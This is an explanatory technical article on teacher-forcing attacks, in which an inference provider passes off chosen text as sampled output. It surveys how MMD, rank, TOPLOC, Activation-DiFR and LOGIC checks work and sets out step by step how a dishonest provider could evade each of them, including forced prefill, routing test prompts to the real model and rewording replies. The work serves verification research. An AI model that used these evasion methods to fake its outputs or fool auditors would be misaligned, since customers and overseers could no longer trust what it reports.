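# Teacher-forcing attacks on language model APIs: passing off chosen text as sampled output

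## How a model's reply is produced and how a chosen reply can be passed off as one

In a teacher-forcing attack, a company that sells access to a language model passes off text the model did not produce as the model's reply. The company runs the text through the model and returns it to the customer along with the internal numbers the model computed. These numbers are genuine and come from the model the customer paid for, so only the claim that the model chose the words is false.

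The attack arises in the market for inference, where providers run trained models for customers. A customer sends a prompt through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back, but cannot see what the provider's machines did. A verifier checks the replies, usually with a trusted copy of the advertised model, called the reference model. Researchers have proposed several such checks since 2024, but some of them completely fail to detect forced text, which is chosen by other means and then run through the advertised model.

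The attack has no settled name. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for fingerprinting a model's internal values, discusses it under speculative decoding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents two methods for checking a provider's work, describes the problem as the difference between showing that a reply can be reconstructed and showing that the model generated it.

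### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes one score, the logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Other settings change them as follows.

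| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |

Top-p, in the last row, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p and drops the rest. A and B together have a probability of 0.9, which exceeds 0.85, so top-p drops C, and A and B share its probability. At temperature 0, the engine always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

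Above temperature 0, the engine draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. One common procedure lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that A covers 0 to 0.7, B covers 0.7 to 0.9 and C covers the rest, and then picks a point on the line with a pseudorandom number generator. If the point is 0.83, the token is B. (The widely used inference engine vLLM uses a different procedure, Gumbel-max sampling, which draws with the same probabilities.) The generator's numbers look random, but a starting number called the sampling seed determines all of them. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the engine picks the same tokens. It appends each token to the text, computes new logits and draws again until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit.

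The engine processes all the prompt's tokens in one parallel pass, called prefill, because they are available at the start. It generates the reply one token at a time, in a phase called decode, because each step needs the token that the previous step produced. The mathematical operations are the same in both phases, but decode is slower because every step has to read the model's weights from the chip's memory again, as Ong and colleagues explain. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode.

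### Teacher forcing

Someone can feed the engine a different token from the one it sampled, and the engine will continue from that token. Doing this at every position is called teacher forcing.

Teacher forcing comes from training, where the model receives an existing text and predicts each token from the ones before it. If the text continues with C, and the model gives C a probability of 0.1, training scores the model on that 0.1. It then supplies C as context for the next position, even though the model would most often have picked A. The existing text is the teacher, and its tokens override the model's own choices. Because the whole text is already available, the model can process every position in a single parallel pass.

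Verifiers use the same operation on finished replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow and a fast version. The slow version processes the received reply one position at a time. At each position, it computes the token the model would have picked, compares it with the received token, and appends the received token whether or not the two match. The fast version joins the prompt and the reply into one sequence and computes the logits for all positions in a single prefill.

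### The attack

A dishonest provider can turn this around. The attack takes four steps:

1. The provider receives a prompt and gets a reply from somewhere else: a cheaper model, a store of old replies, an employee.
2. It splits that reply into the advertised model's own tokens. Vocabularies differ between models, and a token number that the advertised model lacks would give the game away at once.
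3. It runs the prompt and the reply through the advertised model in one prefill pass, and records whatever evidence the customer expects, such as log probabilities or an activation fingerprint (a short summary of the model's internal values that a verifier can recompute and compare).
4. It returns the text and the evidence in the format that an honest service would use.

Ong and colleagues describe this case for their own method, TOPLOC. The provider generates the text with a small model, computes the internal values with the large one, splits them into the chunks the protocol requires, and passes verification. They state that TOPLOC cannot detect this, and that a remedy would have to examine how the provider sampled the tokens. They call it speculative decoding, which is a little misleading because the provider never rejects any of the small model's tokens. In the usual form of speculative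 decoding, a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects each one, by a rule that can preserve the large model's own distribution.

The problem soon came up in a working system. Prime Intellect, where most of the TOPLOC team worked, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on text that strangers' computers generated, and it rewarded those strangers for each batch that passed validation. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), the report on that run, describes the cheat in which a small model generates the tokens and the large one only prefills them, and a separate check on token probabilities added to catch it.

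Customers have long used a similar technique, called prefilling, that can be confused with the attack. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of developer documentation, explains how a user can write the opening words of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from there. Those words are forced tokens in the sense above, but the user knows where they end, and the model samples everything after them. In the attack, the provider forces the whole reply and hides this from the user. Prefilling is also becoming rarer. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a maker of agent software, notes that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. That restriction applies only to customers, since a provider who holds the weights can still run any sequence through them.

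### Why the evidence matches

The attack works because of the way these models pass information along a text. They use causal attention, which means that the computation at any position can draw on that position and earlier ones, never on later ones. The first layer turns each token into a list of numbers. Every further layer computes its numbers at position t from the previous layer's numbers at positions 1 to t. Going up layer by layer, the internal state at position t therefore comes out as a function of the weights and the first t tokens, and of nothing else:

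h_t = F_θ(x_1, …, x_t)

The whole design of *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for checking inference on networks of untrusted machines, depends on this property. The verifier joins the prompt and reply and runs one forward pass, which recovers all the hidden states that the original machine computed token by token.

The random draw, temperature, top-p and the seed do not appear in the formula. They affect the computation only by determining which token is selected. Once B is in the sequence, the state that follows is the same whether a pseudorandom number of 0.83 selected B or an employee typed it.

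This limits what a check can prove if its evidence is computed only from the weights, the prompt and the reply. An honest provider and a forger who return the same reply also return the same evidence, apart from rounding, and a verifier with the reference model could compute that evidence on its own. The evidence therefore proves that somebody ran the right weights over the text, but not how the text was chosen. Karvonen and colleagues call it a proof of "reconstructability" as opposed to "generation authenticity".

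Such a check can use only the text itself. The verifier can compute the text's probability by multiplying the probabilities that the reference model gives to each token in turn, and can reject replies that the model would hardly ever produce. Suppose the reply is a single token, C, which an honest provider would return one time in ten. Its log probability is −2.30 whether the provider sampled C or chose it deliberately, so this value cannot prove that the provider cheated.

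Longer replies give the verifier more evidence, but not enough to determine whether a reply was sampled or chosen. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at each of 1,000 positions (real text is far less regular). Honest sampling yields roughly 700 As, 200 Bs and 100 Cs, and is extremely unlikely to produce 1,000 Cs. But a forger could arrange 700 As, 200 Bs and 100 Cs in any order they chose, and the sequence would be exactly as probable as any honest one with the same counts. To tell the two apart, a verifier needs some fact beyond the prompt, text and weights, such as the sampling seed, or many more replies to the same prompt.

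### Rounding, and why exact replay fails

Rounding limits how strict any check can be. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A forward pass contains a huge number of additions, and their order depends on the hardware and software.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines measured how much a model's replies vary at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, generated 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a passage about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

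Thinking Machines found that a customer's reply depends slightly on how busy the server is. The server groups requests from many customers into batches, whose size changes with the load, and the standard routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The usual explanation for such variation is instead that the cores of parallel chips finish in an unpredictable order. When the researchers used routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention routine.

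That fix works only for one model on one type of device with one software stack, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that real providers differ in all of these. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that the number and version of graphics processors also change greedy replies, and that in reasoning models a tiny early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

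In the three-token example, a tiny rounding difference can change the sampled token. If the seed gives the point 0.6999, the token is A when A's probability is computed as 0.7000, but B when rounding on another machine makes it 0.6998. Every later state then differs between the two runs because the preceding text differs.

A verifier who generated a fresh reply and demanded a match would therefore frequently accuse honest providers. Forcing the received text through the reference model avoids this, because both sides work from the same tokens at every position and a small error cannot change the context. The states still contain some numerical noise, so the verifier has to set a tolerance.

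Honest states come from decode and forced ones usually come from prefill. The two can add numbers in different orders, so their numerical errors can differ. Ong and colleagues found that the mismatch between decode and the verifier's prefill grows moderately as a reply gets longer. A forged reply produced by prefill might therefore be detectable because it matches the verifier's numbers too closely. But an honest provider whose machines resemble the verifier's would also match unusually closely, so Karvonen and colleagues chose to treat only excess divergence as suspicious. A careful forger could also force the tokens one by one through decode, which would reproduce the honest pattern of errors but take longer than prefill.

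### Two motives

A provider might do this to save computation or to control what the customer reads. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an untrusted cloud company could return cached or templated replies at inference to avoid running the model, or alter and inject replies to steer a client's decisions, spread misinformation or extract data. A forced pass would help disguise either kind of reply as sampled output.

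A provider who cheats to save money loses part of the saving by hiding it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that valid fingerprints require a forward pass through the correct model, which restores the costs the provider was trying to avoid. This is largely right, but the provider can run that pass at prefill speed, which is faster than decode, and so keeps some of the saving. The provider also has to cheat on a large share of the traffic to make it worthwhile, which makes the cheating easy to find by spot checks. If a verifier checks one reply in a hundred at random, a provider who forges 1,000 replies has about a 1 in 23,000 chance that none of them is checked.

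A provider that wants to steer the customer is much harder to catch than one that wants to save money. One forged reply may be enough, and the same audit of one reply in a hundred has a 99% chance of not examining it. The provider can also let the advertised model write an honest reply and then change only the word that matters. Swapping an A for a C lowers the log probability of the reply by 1.95. Over 300 positions like those in the example, the log probability of honest replies has a standard deviation of about 12, so the change is well within normal variation. Checks that add up evidence over thousands of tokens are suited to detecting fraud meant to save money, but a single altered word gives them very little evidence.

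### Whether anyone has done it

So far the attack appears in threat models and pre-emptive defences. None of the 2026 measurements of commercial API services documents a provider that deliberately passed off forced text.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's own API and about 37 percent through the resellers. These results fit the quiet substitution of another model, a cruder method than passing off chosen text as sampled output. The researchers say their evidence does not establish what the operators intended.

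A later test by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *What the Middleman Delivers*, gave a milder picture. They compared 20 relays, services that forward requests to a model's maker, with the official APIs for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In the first round, they flagged answers from seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten more expensive ones as different from the official reference. When they retested 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, seven pairs gained or lost a flag. They also screened 3,332 replies to coding and setup requests for harmful insertions and confirmed none, and they accuse no provider of malice. But their requests were harmless and fixed, so the test would have missed a relay that tampered only with certain customers' replies or only in long agent sessions.

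*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined the routers that carry requests between AI agents and model providers, and found some that maliciously altered the traffic. This is the closest documented case to an attack with the steering motive, but the routers edited replies in transit and did not run the edited text back through the model.

There are no known cases of a provider using teacher-forcing to pass off a chosen reply as sampled output, but this is weak evidence about what providers would do if customers commonly demanded evidence from the model's internals along with the text. Forcing is useful only when customers make such demands. If a customer sees only text, the provider can cheat by using a cheaper model or editing the reply.

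## From 2024: comparing many replies with the reference model

Customers who see only text can still check a provider if they collect enough replies. They send the same prompts to the provider and to the reference model, and test whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. The test uses only the words, so a provider who routinely forces a small model's text through the advertised model is as easy to catch as one who simply serves the small model. Because the test compares sets of replies, it cannot show whether any single reply was sampled from the advertised model.

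### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this idea into a formal statistical test. The verifier measures how similar replies are within the API set, within the reference set, and between the two. If the API serves the advertised model, an API reply should resemble a reference reply about as much as two reference replies resemble each other.

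Their measure of resemblance is crude. It takes two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then

MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2 E[k(r, a)]

Here r and r′ are replies from the reference model, a and a′ are replies from the API, k is the number of matching positions, and E is the average over many pairs. Suppose each reply is a single token, and the reference model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The provider secretly serves a cheaper model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two reference replies match with probability 0.54, two API replies match with probability 0.38, and a reference reply and an API reply match with probability 0.43. The MMD is 0.54 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.06. If the provider served the reference model, the MMD would be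 0.

Finite samples differ by chance even when the provider is honest, so the verifier needs a threshold. The verifier can set one by shuffling the replies between the two sets at random, recomputing the distance, and repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the original, the verifier flags the API.

A stricter measure would count two replies as alike only if they were identical. With enough data it would detect any difference, but a few hundred replies of 50 tokens each may contain no duplicates. Counting matching positions works with small samples, but it compares only how often each token appears at each position, so two models that differ only in how the tokens combine would have a distance of zero.

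Gao and colleagues tested for watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and an average of ten replies per prompt. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, but the test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full precision. Replacing the model with a different one was easier to detect, and the test caught every such swap except those within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four.

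In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints, through which nine companies served four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

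A failure shows that the replies differ from the reference but not why. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference model's, which could be due to a changed sampling setting or a changed model. Zhang and colleagues, who audited the shadow APIs, tried the test on endpoints whose true models they knew. It wrongly flagged endpoints serving the claimed model 4.67% of the time and missed substituted models 18.67% of the time. They caution that a pass does not certify faithful service, even during the test period.

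### Ranking one reply among a hundred

Asking the same question ten times is unusual, so a provider might notice it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that sends each prompt to the API only once, so the prompts can be ordinary user questions. The verifier generates 100 replies to the same prompt with the reference model, scores all 101 replies, and records where the API's reply ranks.

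The score is the average logarithm of the ranks that the reference model gives the tokens in the reply. At each position, the model's most probable token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. A reply made up entirely of the model's top choices scores 0, and more surprising replies score higher. The researchers compared five scores, including the log probability of the reply, and this one separated models best.

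If the provider is honest, the API's reply is one more draw from the distribution that produced the other 100, so it is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places. Over many prompts, the places of the API's replies should spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1.

Many replies tie in the three-token example. An honest provider returns A, which has the lowest score, 70% of the time. The verifier breaks ties at random, which spreads the As evenly between 0 and 0.7, the Bs between 0.7 and 0.9, and the Cs between 0.9 and 1. If a provider returned A 90% of the time, 90% of its replies would fall in the lowest 70% of the scale.

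To measure such crowding, the verifier sorts the n places from lowest to highest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

Here r_(i) is the i-th lowest place, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would lie if the places were evenly spaced. The verifier flags the provider if ω² exceeds the 95th percentile of the values an honest provider would produce.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test with 100 prompts and replies of at most 30 tokens. They varied the share of replies produced by a substitute from 0 to 100%, and averaged the test's power over that range. An average of 1 would mean the test always caught the provider, and a test that flagged 5% of providers at random would average 0.05.

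| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test did no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, because their outputs are too close to the originals' for 100 short replies to show a difference. It was far better at detecting hidden instructions, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider secretly added a prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

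The rank test was also less affected by a harmless quirk in a commercial service. Hugging Face's API dropped the space at the start of each Mistral reply, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test, which compared characters in this experiment, flagged the service every time. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged it only 21% of the time. The rank test had flagged it 19% of the time without this correction.

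The rank test requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only for open models. Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider who knew the method. They suggest that such a provider could use the real model to answer prompts likely to produce unusual scores.

### Mixing models and rerouting tests

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied providers who try to avoid detection. One simple method is to serve the substitute only some of the time. The researchers mixed replies from large Llama models with replies from their 8-bit versions and applied the MMD test. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit version.

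A provider can also detect test prompts, send only those to the real model, and use the substitute for all other traffic. Cai and colleagues point out that this trivially defeats any check that relies on known prompts, such as a public benchmark. The rank test is harder to evade this way because its prompts resemble everyday use.

Other checks on text did poorly even without such tricks. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from the originals were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name reveals at best its family and maker, and a hidden instruction can change the answer. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider, and saw more promise in trusted hardware.

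The tests can also report a substitution when the provider is honest. Many providers add their own instructions to a customer's prompt, which changes the wording of the replies but not the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that with such instructions in place, the MMD test wrongly reported a substitution in 67% of cases and the rank test in 53%. The paper proposed offering the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar services, and recording which one it picks. This cut the false alarms to 7%. Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the customer was promised, since a customer who paid for the model without added instructions did not get that.

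### Single-token fingerprints

By 2026, researchers could run this kind of test very cheaply, using one-word answers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) gave models requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at answering randomly, and the pattern of their answers differs from model to model. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while GPT-4o mainly answered 42, 37 or 57.

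Bruckner used ten such requests, each in four languages (40 prompts), and collected 326,047 answers from 165 models for $34.44. The verifier checks an endpoint by comparing its answers to each prompt with those of a trusted copy. The distance between the two sets of answers runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The endpoint passes if the average distance is below a threshold.

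A stricter threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more honest endpoints. Bruckner reported the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest endpoints rejected equals the share of impostors accepted. That rate was 7.3% with all 40 prompts, 9.5% with 16 prompts (240 queries), 10.6% with eight (about 120 queries) and 23.3% with one.

Those figures come from comparing two halves of the same model's answers, which is an easy case. When the trusted copy ran at a different provider, the test's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before answering, because their answers are not direct samples.

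*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test built from multiple-choice requests. An audit takes 250 requests and costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models priced in the paper. The test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute.

Another approach is to look for changes over time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which a model's two most probable first tokens are almost tied. Repeated requests then produce more than one answer even at temperature 0, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Their test, which they tried on 131 endpoints, costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only text. But it compares an endpoint with its own past, so it would miss a provider who had cheated consistently from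 the start.

A dishonest provider can answer short test questions honestly at almost no cost. When asked for a random colour, for example, it gains nothing by choosing the answer itself and can let the real model produce the single token. Miao and colleagues warn that a provider who recognises the test requests can treat them differently from ordinary traffic. Bruckner proposes rewording the requests and hiding them among normal ones, but did not test whether the fingerprints survive rewording.

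### One forged reply in a thousand

Suppose a provider forges one in every 1,000 replies and samples the rest honestly. A verifier picks 500 replies at random and applies the rank test. The chance that none of the 500 is forged is 61%, the chance that exactly one is forged is 30%, and the chance that two or more are forged is 9%.

The test is very unlikely to detect a single forged reply. One reply can change the share of places below any point on the scale by at most 1/500, or 0.002. Near the middle of the scale, chance alone typically changes that share by about 0.022, which is 11 times as much.

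How many replies the verifier would need depends on how recognisable the forgeries are. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, worked this out for providers who replace only a fraction of replies. In the easiest case, forged replies often have some feature that honest ones almost never have. The number of replies needed is then

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where ε is the fraction of replies that are forged, q is the chance that a forged reply has the feature, and δ is the chance of missing the fraud that the verifier will accept. If one reply in 1,000 is forged, every forgery has the feature, and the verifier accepts a 5% chance of missing it, this gives about 3,000 replies. With 500, the chance of catching the provider is only 39%.

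Forgeries that resemble honest replies are much harder to find, because the number of replies needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Suppose every forged reply is C, which an honest provider returns 10% of the time. The share of Cs then rises from 10% to 10.09%. Detecting that difference with 5% false alarms and 5% misses would take about 1.2 million replies. A sample of 500 honest replies contains about 50 Cs, give or take 7, so one extra C would not stand out.

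Zhang, Zhang and Qin's experiments show that substitution is easier to detect when it is more frequent. On commercial models with clearly different outputs, they needed about 64 queries to detect it when 5% of replies came from a substitute and about eight when 40% did.

Assuming random sampling also favors the verifier, because a provider who wants to steer one customer can forge only the replies to that customer, or only those on one subject. If the verifier's prompts fall outside that target, none of the replies will be forged, however many the verifier collects.

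The verifier could instead apply the rank test to the one reply that the customer is worried about, but this would produce only one number. Suppose the reply scores 0.97. An honest provider's replies score that high or higher 3% of the time, so a verifier who treated this score as proof of forgery would wrongly flag 3% of an honest provider's replies. Other scores for a single reply, such as its cross-entropy (the average negative log probability of its tokens), have the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues note that the MMD and rank tests check whether replies fit the model's distribution, not whether they follow from a particular sampling seed. A forger with the model's weights can also compute the rank score in advance and reword the reply until its score is near the middle of the scale.

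## January 2025: fingerprints of internal states, which forced text also passes

A verifier can get much more evidence from a single reply if the provider also returns some of the model's internal values. Two models often pick the same next word but compute different internal values. In January 2025, Ong and colleagues published TOPLOC, which condenses these values into an activation fingerprint of about 8 bytes per token. TOPLOC catches a provider who runs the wrong model and reports what that model computed, but not one who runs the right model over text that came from elsewhere.

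### How TOPLOC works

A language model computes its logits from the final hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers for the current token (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Ong and colleagues calculate that storing all of these numbers for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes for Llama-3.1-70B. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values, once every 32 tokens, which cuts the total to about 3.3 gigabytes.

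The largest values are also the most reproducible. Small ones often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling out, which can give exactly zero on one machine and a small number on another. The researchers checked this on 2,000 queries by comparing each value's exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its power of two. The exponents from generation and recomputation matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

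A fingerprint has to record the positions and sizes of the largest values. Listing both would take about 6 bytes per value. TOPLOC saves space by treating each position as an x coordinate and each value as a y coordinate, and sending a polynomial that passes through all the points. For two points, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the two largest values are 11, at position 12, and 5, at position 30.

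1. The provider picks a divisor that leaves a different remainder for each position. Dividing by 7 leaves 5 and 2.
2. It finds the line through (5, 11) and (2, 5), which is y = 2x + 1.
3. It sends the divisor, 7, and the coefficients, 2 and 1.
4. The verifier runs the prompt and reply through the reference model in one prefill pass and finds its own two largest values. If they are at positions 12 and 30, the remainders are again 5 and 2, and the line gives 11 and 5. The verifier compares these with its own values.

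If the verifier's largest value were at position 13, the remainder would be 6 and the line would give a value of 13, which would probably not match. The real scheme has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, and does the polynomial arithmetic on integers to avoid further rounding. The coefficients and the divisor together take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

The comparison allows for numerical noise. The researchers mostly used bf16, a 16-bit format that stores a number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The mantissa divides the range between one power of two and the next into 128 steps. The verifier rejects the reply if the exponents differ for more than 90 of the 128 values compared. It also rejects the reply if, among values whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average (4% to 8% of a value) or by a median of more than 8 steps.

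The verifier doesn't have to decode, so checking a reply is faster than generating it, by up to 100 times according to Ong and colleagues.

### What TOPLOC detected and missed

Ong and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 prompts with four models and checked each set against all four. Every reply passed against the model that wrote it and failed against the other three. The test also rejected every reply written under a hidden instruction, such as to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the topic of homelessness, or praise tacos. Every reply failed when the provider computed in bf16 and the verifier expected 32-bit numbers.

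Honest providers always passed, even when their graphics processors or attention routines differed from the verifier's. At least 100 of the 128 exponents matched in every honest case, and the average mantissa difference never exceeded 6.3 steps. But the researchers chose the thresholds after looking at these error statistics, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence about new models and hardware than if the thresholds had been fixed in advance.

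Smaller changes were harder to detect. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was so narrow that Ong and colleagues thought the test might reliably tell them apart only when both sides used the same hardware and attention routine. They did not test compression of the key-value cache, where the engine stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. They also warned that a customer could make an honest provider fail the test by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors.

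The TOPLOC paper concedes that the method does not check how the provider selected the tokens. The 100% detection rates therefore apply only to cheating providers who report the internal values from the run that generated the text.

### Activation-DiFR and LOGIC

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced a simpler fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. Instead of picking out the largest values, it mixes all of them into a few numbers. The provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same projection matrix P, which turns a hidden state a with thousands of entries into a fingerprint f with only a few. This seed has nothing to do with the sampling seed. The provider sends f, the verifier computes its own version f̂ from its own state â, and the score is the distance between them:

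f = Pa,  f̂ = Pâ,  d = ‖f − f̂‖

For example, take a state with four entries and a matrix whose two rows are (½, ½, −½, ½) and (½, −½, −½, −½).

| Who computed it | Internal state | Fingerprint | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | (3, 1, −2, 5) | (5.5, −0.5) | |
| Honest provider, other hardware | (3.1, 1, −2, 4.9) | (5.5, −0.4) | 0.10 |
| Provider with a changed model | (2, 2, −1, 4) | (4.5, −1.5) | 1.41 |

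The distances between the full states are 0.14 and 2. The projection has shrunk both by the same factor, so the changed model is as easy to distinguish from noise as before. In general the factor is only approximately the same. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves the distances between points if it keeps enough dimensions.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 2 tokens. A quantized model usually produces the same token as the original, which gives no direct evidence of a change, but its internal values still differ. Methods that use only the text therefore need far more tokens.

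The new fingerprints also required 25 to 75% less communication than earlier methods. The table shows the average bytes per token needed to detect an 8-bit key-value cache with an AUC of 0.999.

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same hardware | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B, same hardware | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B, different hardware | 7.25 | 32 |

The averages can fall below one byte because the provider sends fingerprints for only some of the tokens. Differences in hardware add noise, so the verifier needs more data to detect a small change.

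TOPLOC did well in this comparison partly because Karvonen and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to its scores for each model. They found that the original method, which uses one set of thresholds for all models, missed minor changes such as quantization. The fingerprints contain enough information to detect these changes, so the weakness is mainly in the thresholds.

Log probabilities can also serve as a fingerprint, and many inference engines already return them. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check that Inference.net built for its network of independently owned graphics processors. For each token, the provider returns the 20 most probable candidates and their log probabilities, which take 25 to 31 bytes after compression. The verifier recomputes the lists at 10 random positions and tests whether the two sets of numbers have the same distribution. On a scale where 1 means no detectable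 difference, honest providers scored above 0.999, an 8-bit version of the model about 0.15, and a smaller model about 0.006.

### Forced text in a fingerprint check

The hidden vitamin advertisement shows how little a provider has to change to pass. Suppose a customer asks how to sleep better. The provider adds the hidden instruction, and the advertised model writes a reply that recommends the supplement. If the provider sends the fingerprints from that run, TOPLOC rejects them. The hidden instruction affected every later state, so the verifier, who has the customer's prompt but not the instruction, computes different values.

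The provider can avoid this by discarding those fingerprints and running the advertised model a second time, without the hidden instruction, on the customer's prompt followed by the finished reply. The verifier will do the same computation.

TOPLOC then finds the same large values in the same positions, apart from numerical noise. Activation-DiFR measures the kind of distance it would for an honest provider, such as the 0.10 in the example, or zero if the two machines round identically. Both results would be the same if a small model or an employee had written the reply.

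LOGIC also passes the reply, even if some of its words are very unlikely. The test compares the provider's list of the 20 most probable tokens at a position with the verifier's list, and does not check whether the returned token is on either. Suppose the model would hardly ever mention a supplement at some position, so the supplement's name is not among the 20 most probable tokens. Both lists omit the name, and they still match.

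Singh nevertheless describes LOGIC as resistant to providers who process the prompt with the advertised model and write the reply with a cheaper one. This argument depends on the provider returning the cheaper model's log probabilities. If the provider runs the finished reply through the advertised model and returns those log probabilities, LOGIC has no difference to detect. Singh also says that TOPLOC validates only the processing of the prompt, but Ong and colleagues also took fingerprints throughout the reply. Forced text passes both methods because the advertised model has processed it and produced the values they check.

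This is why Karvonen and colleagues conclude that fingerprints prove reconstructability but not generation authenticity. A provider could compute them on arbitrary text and "achieve perfect scores despite never using legitimate sampling". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* draws the same conclusion. The two papers share four authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but the argument follows from how the fingerprints are computed and doesn't depend on measurements.

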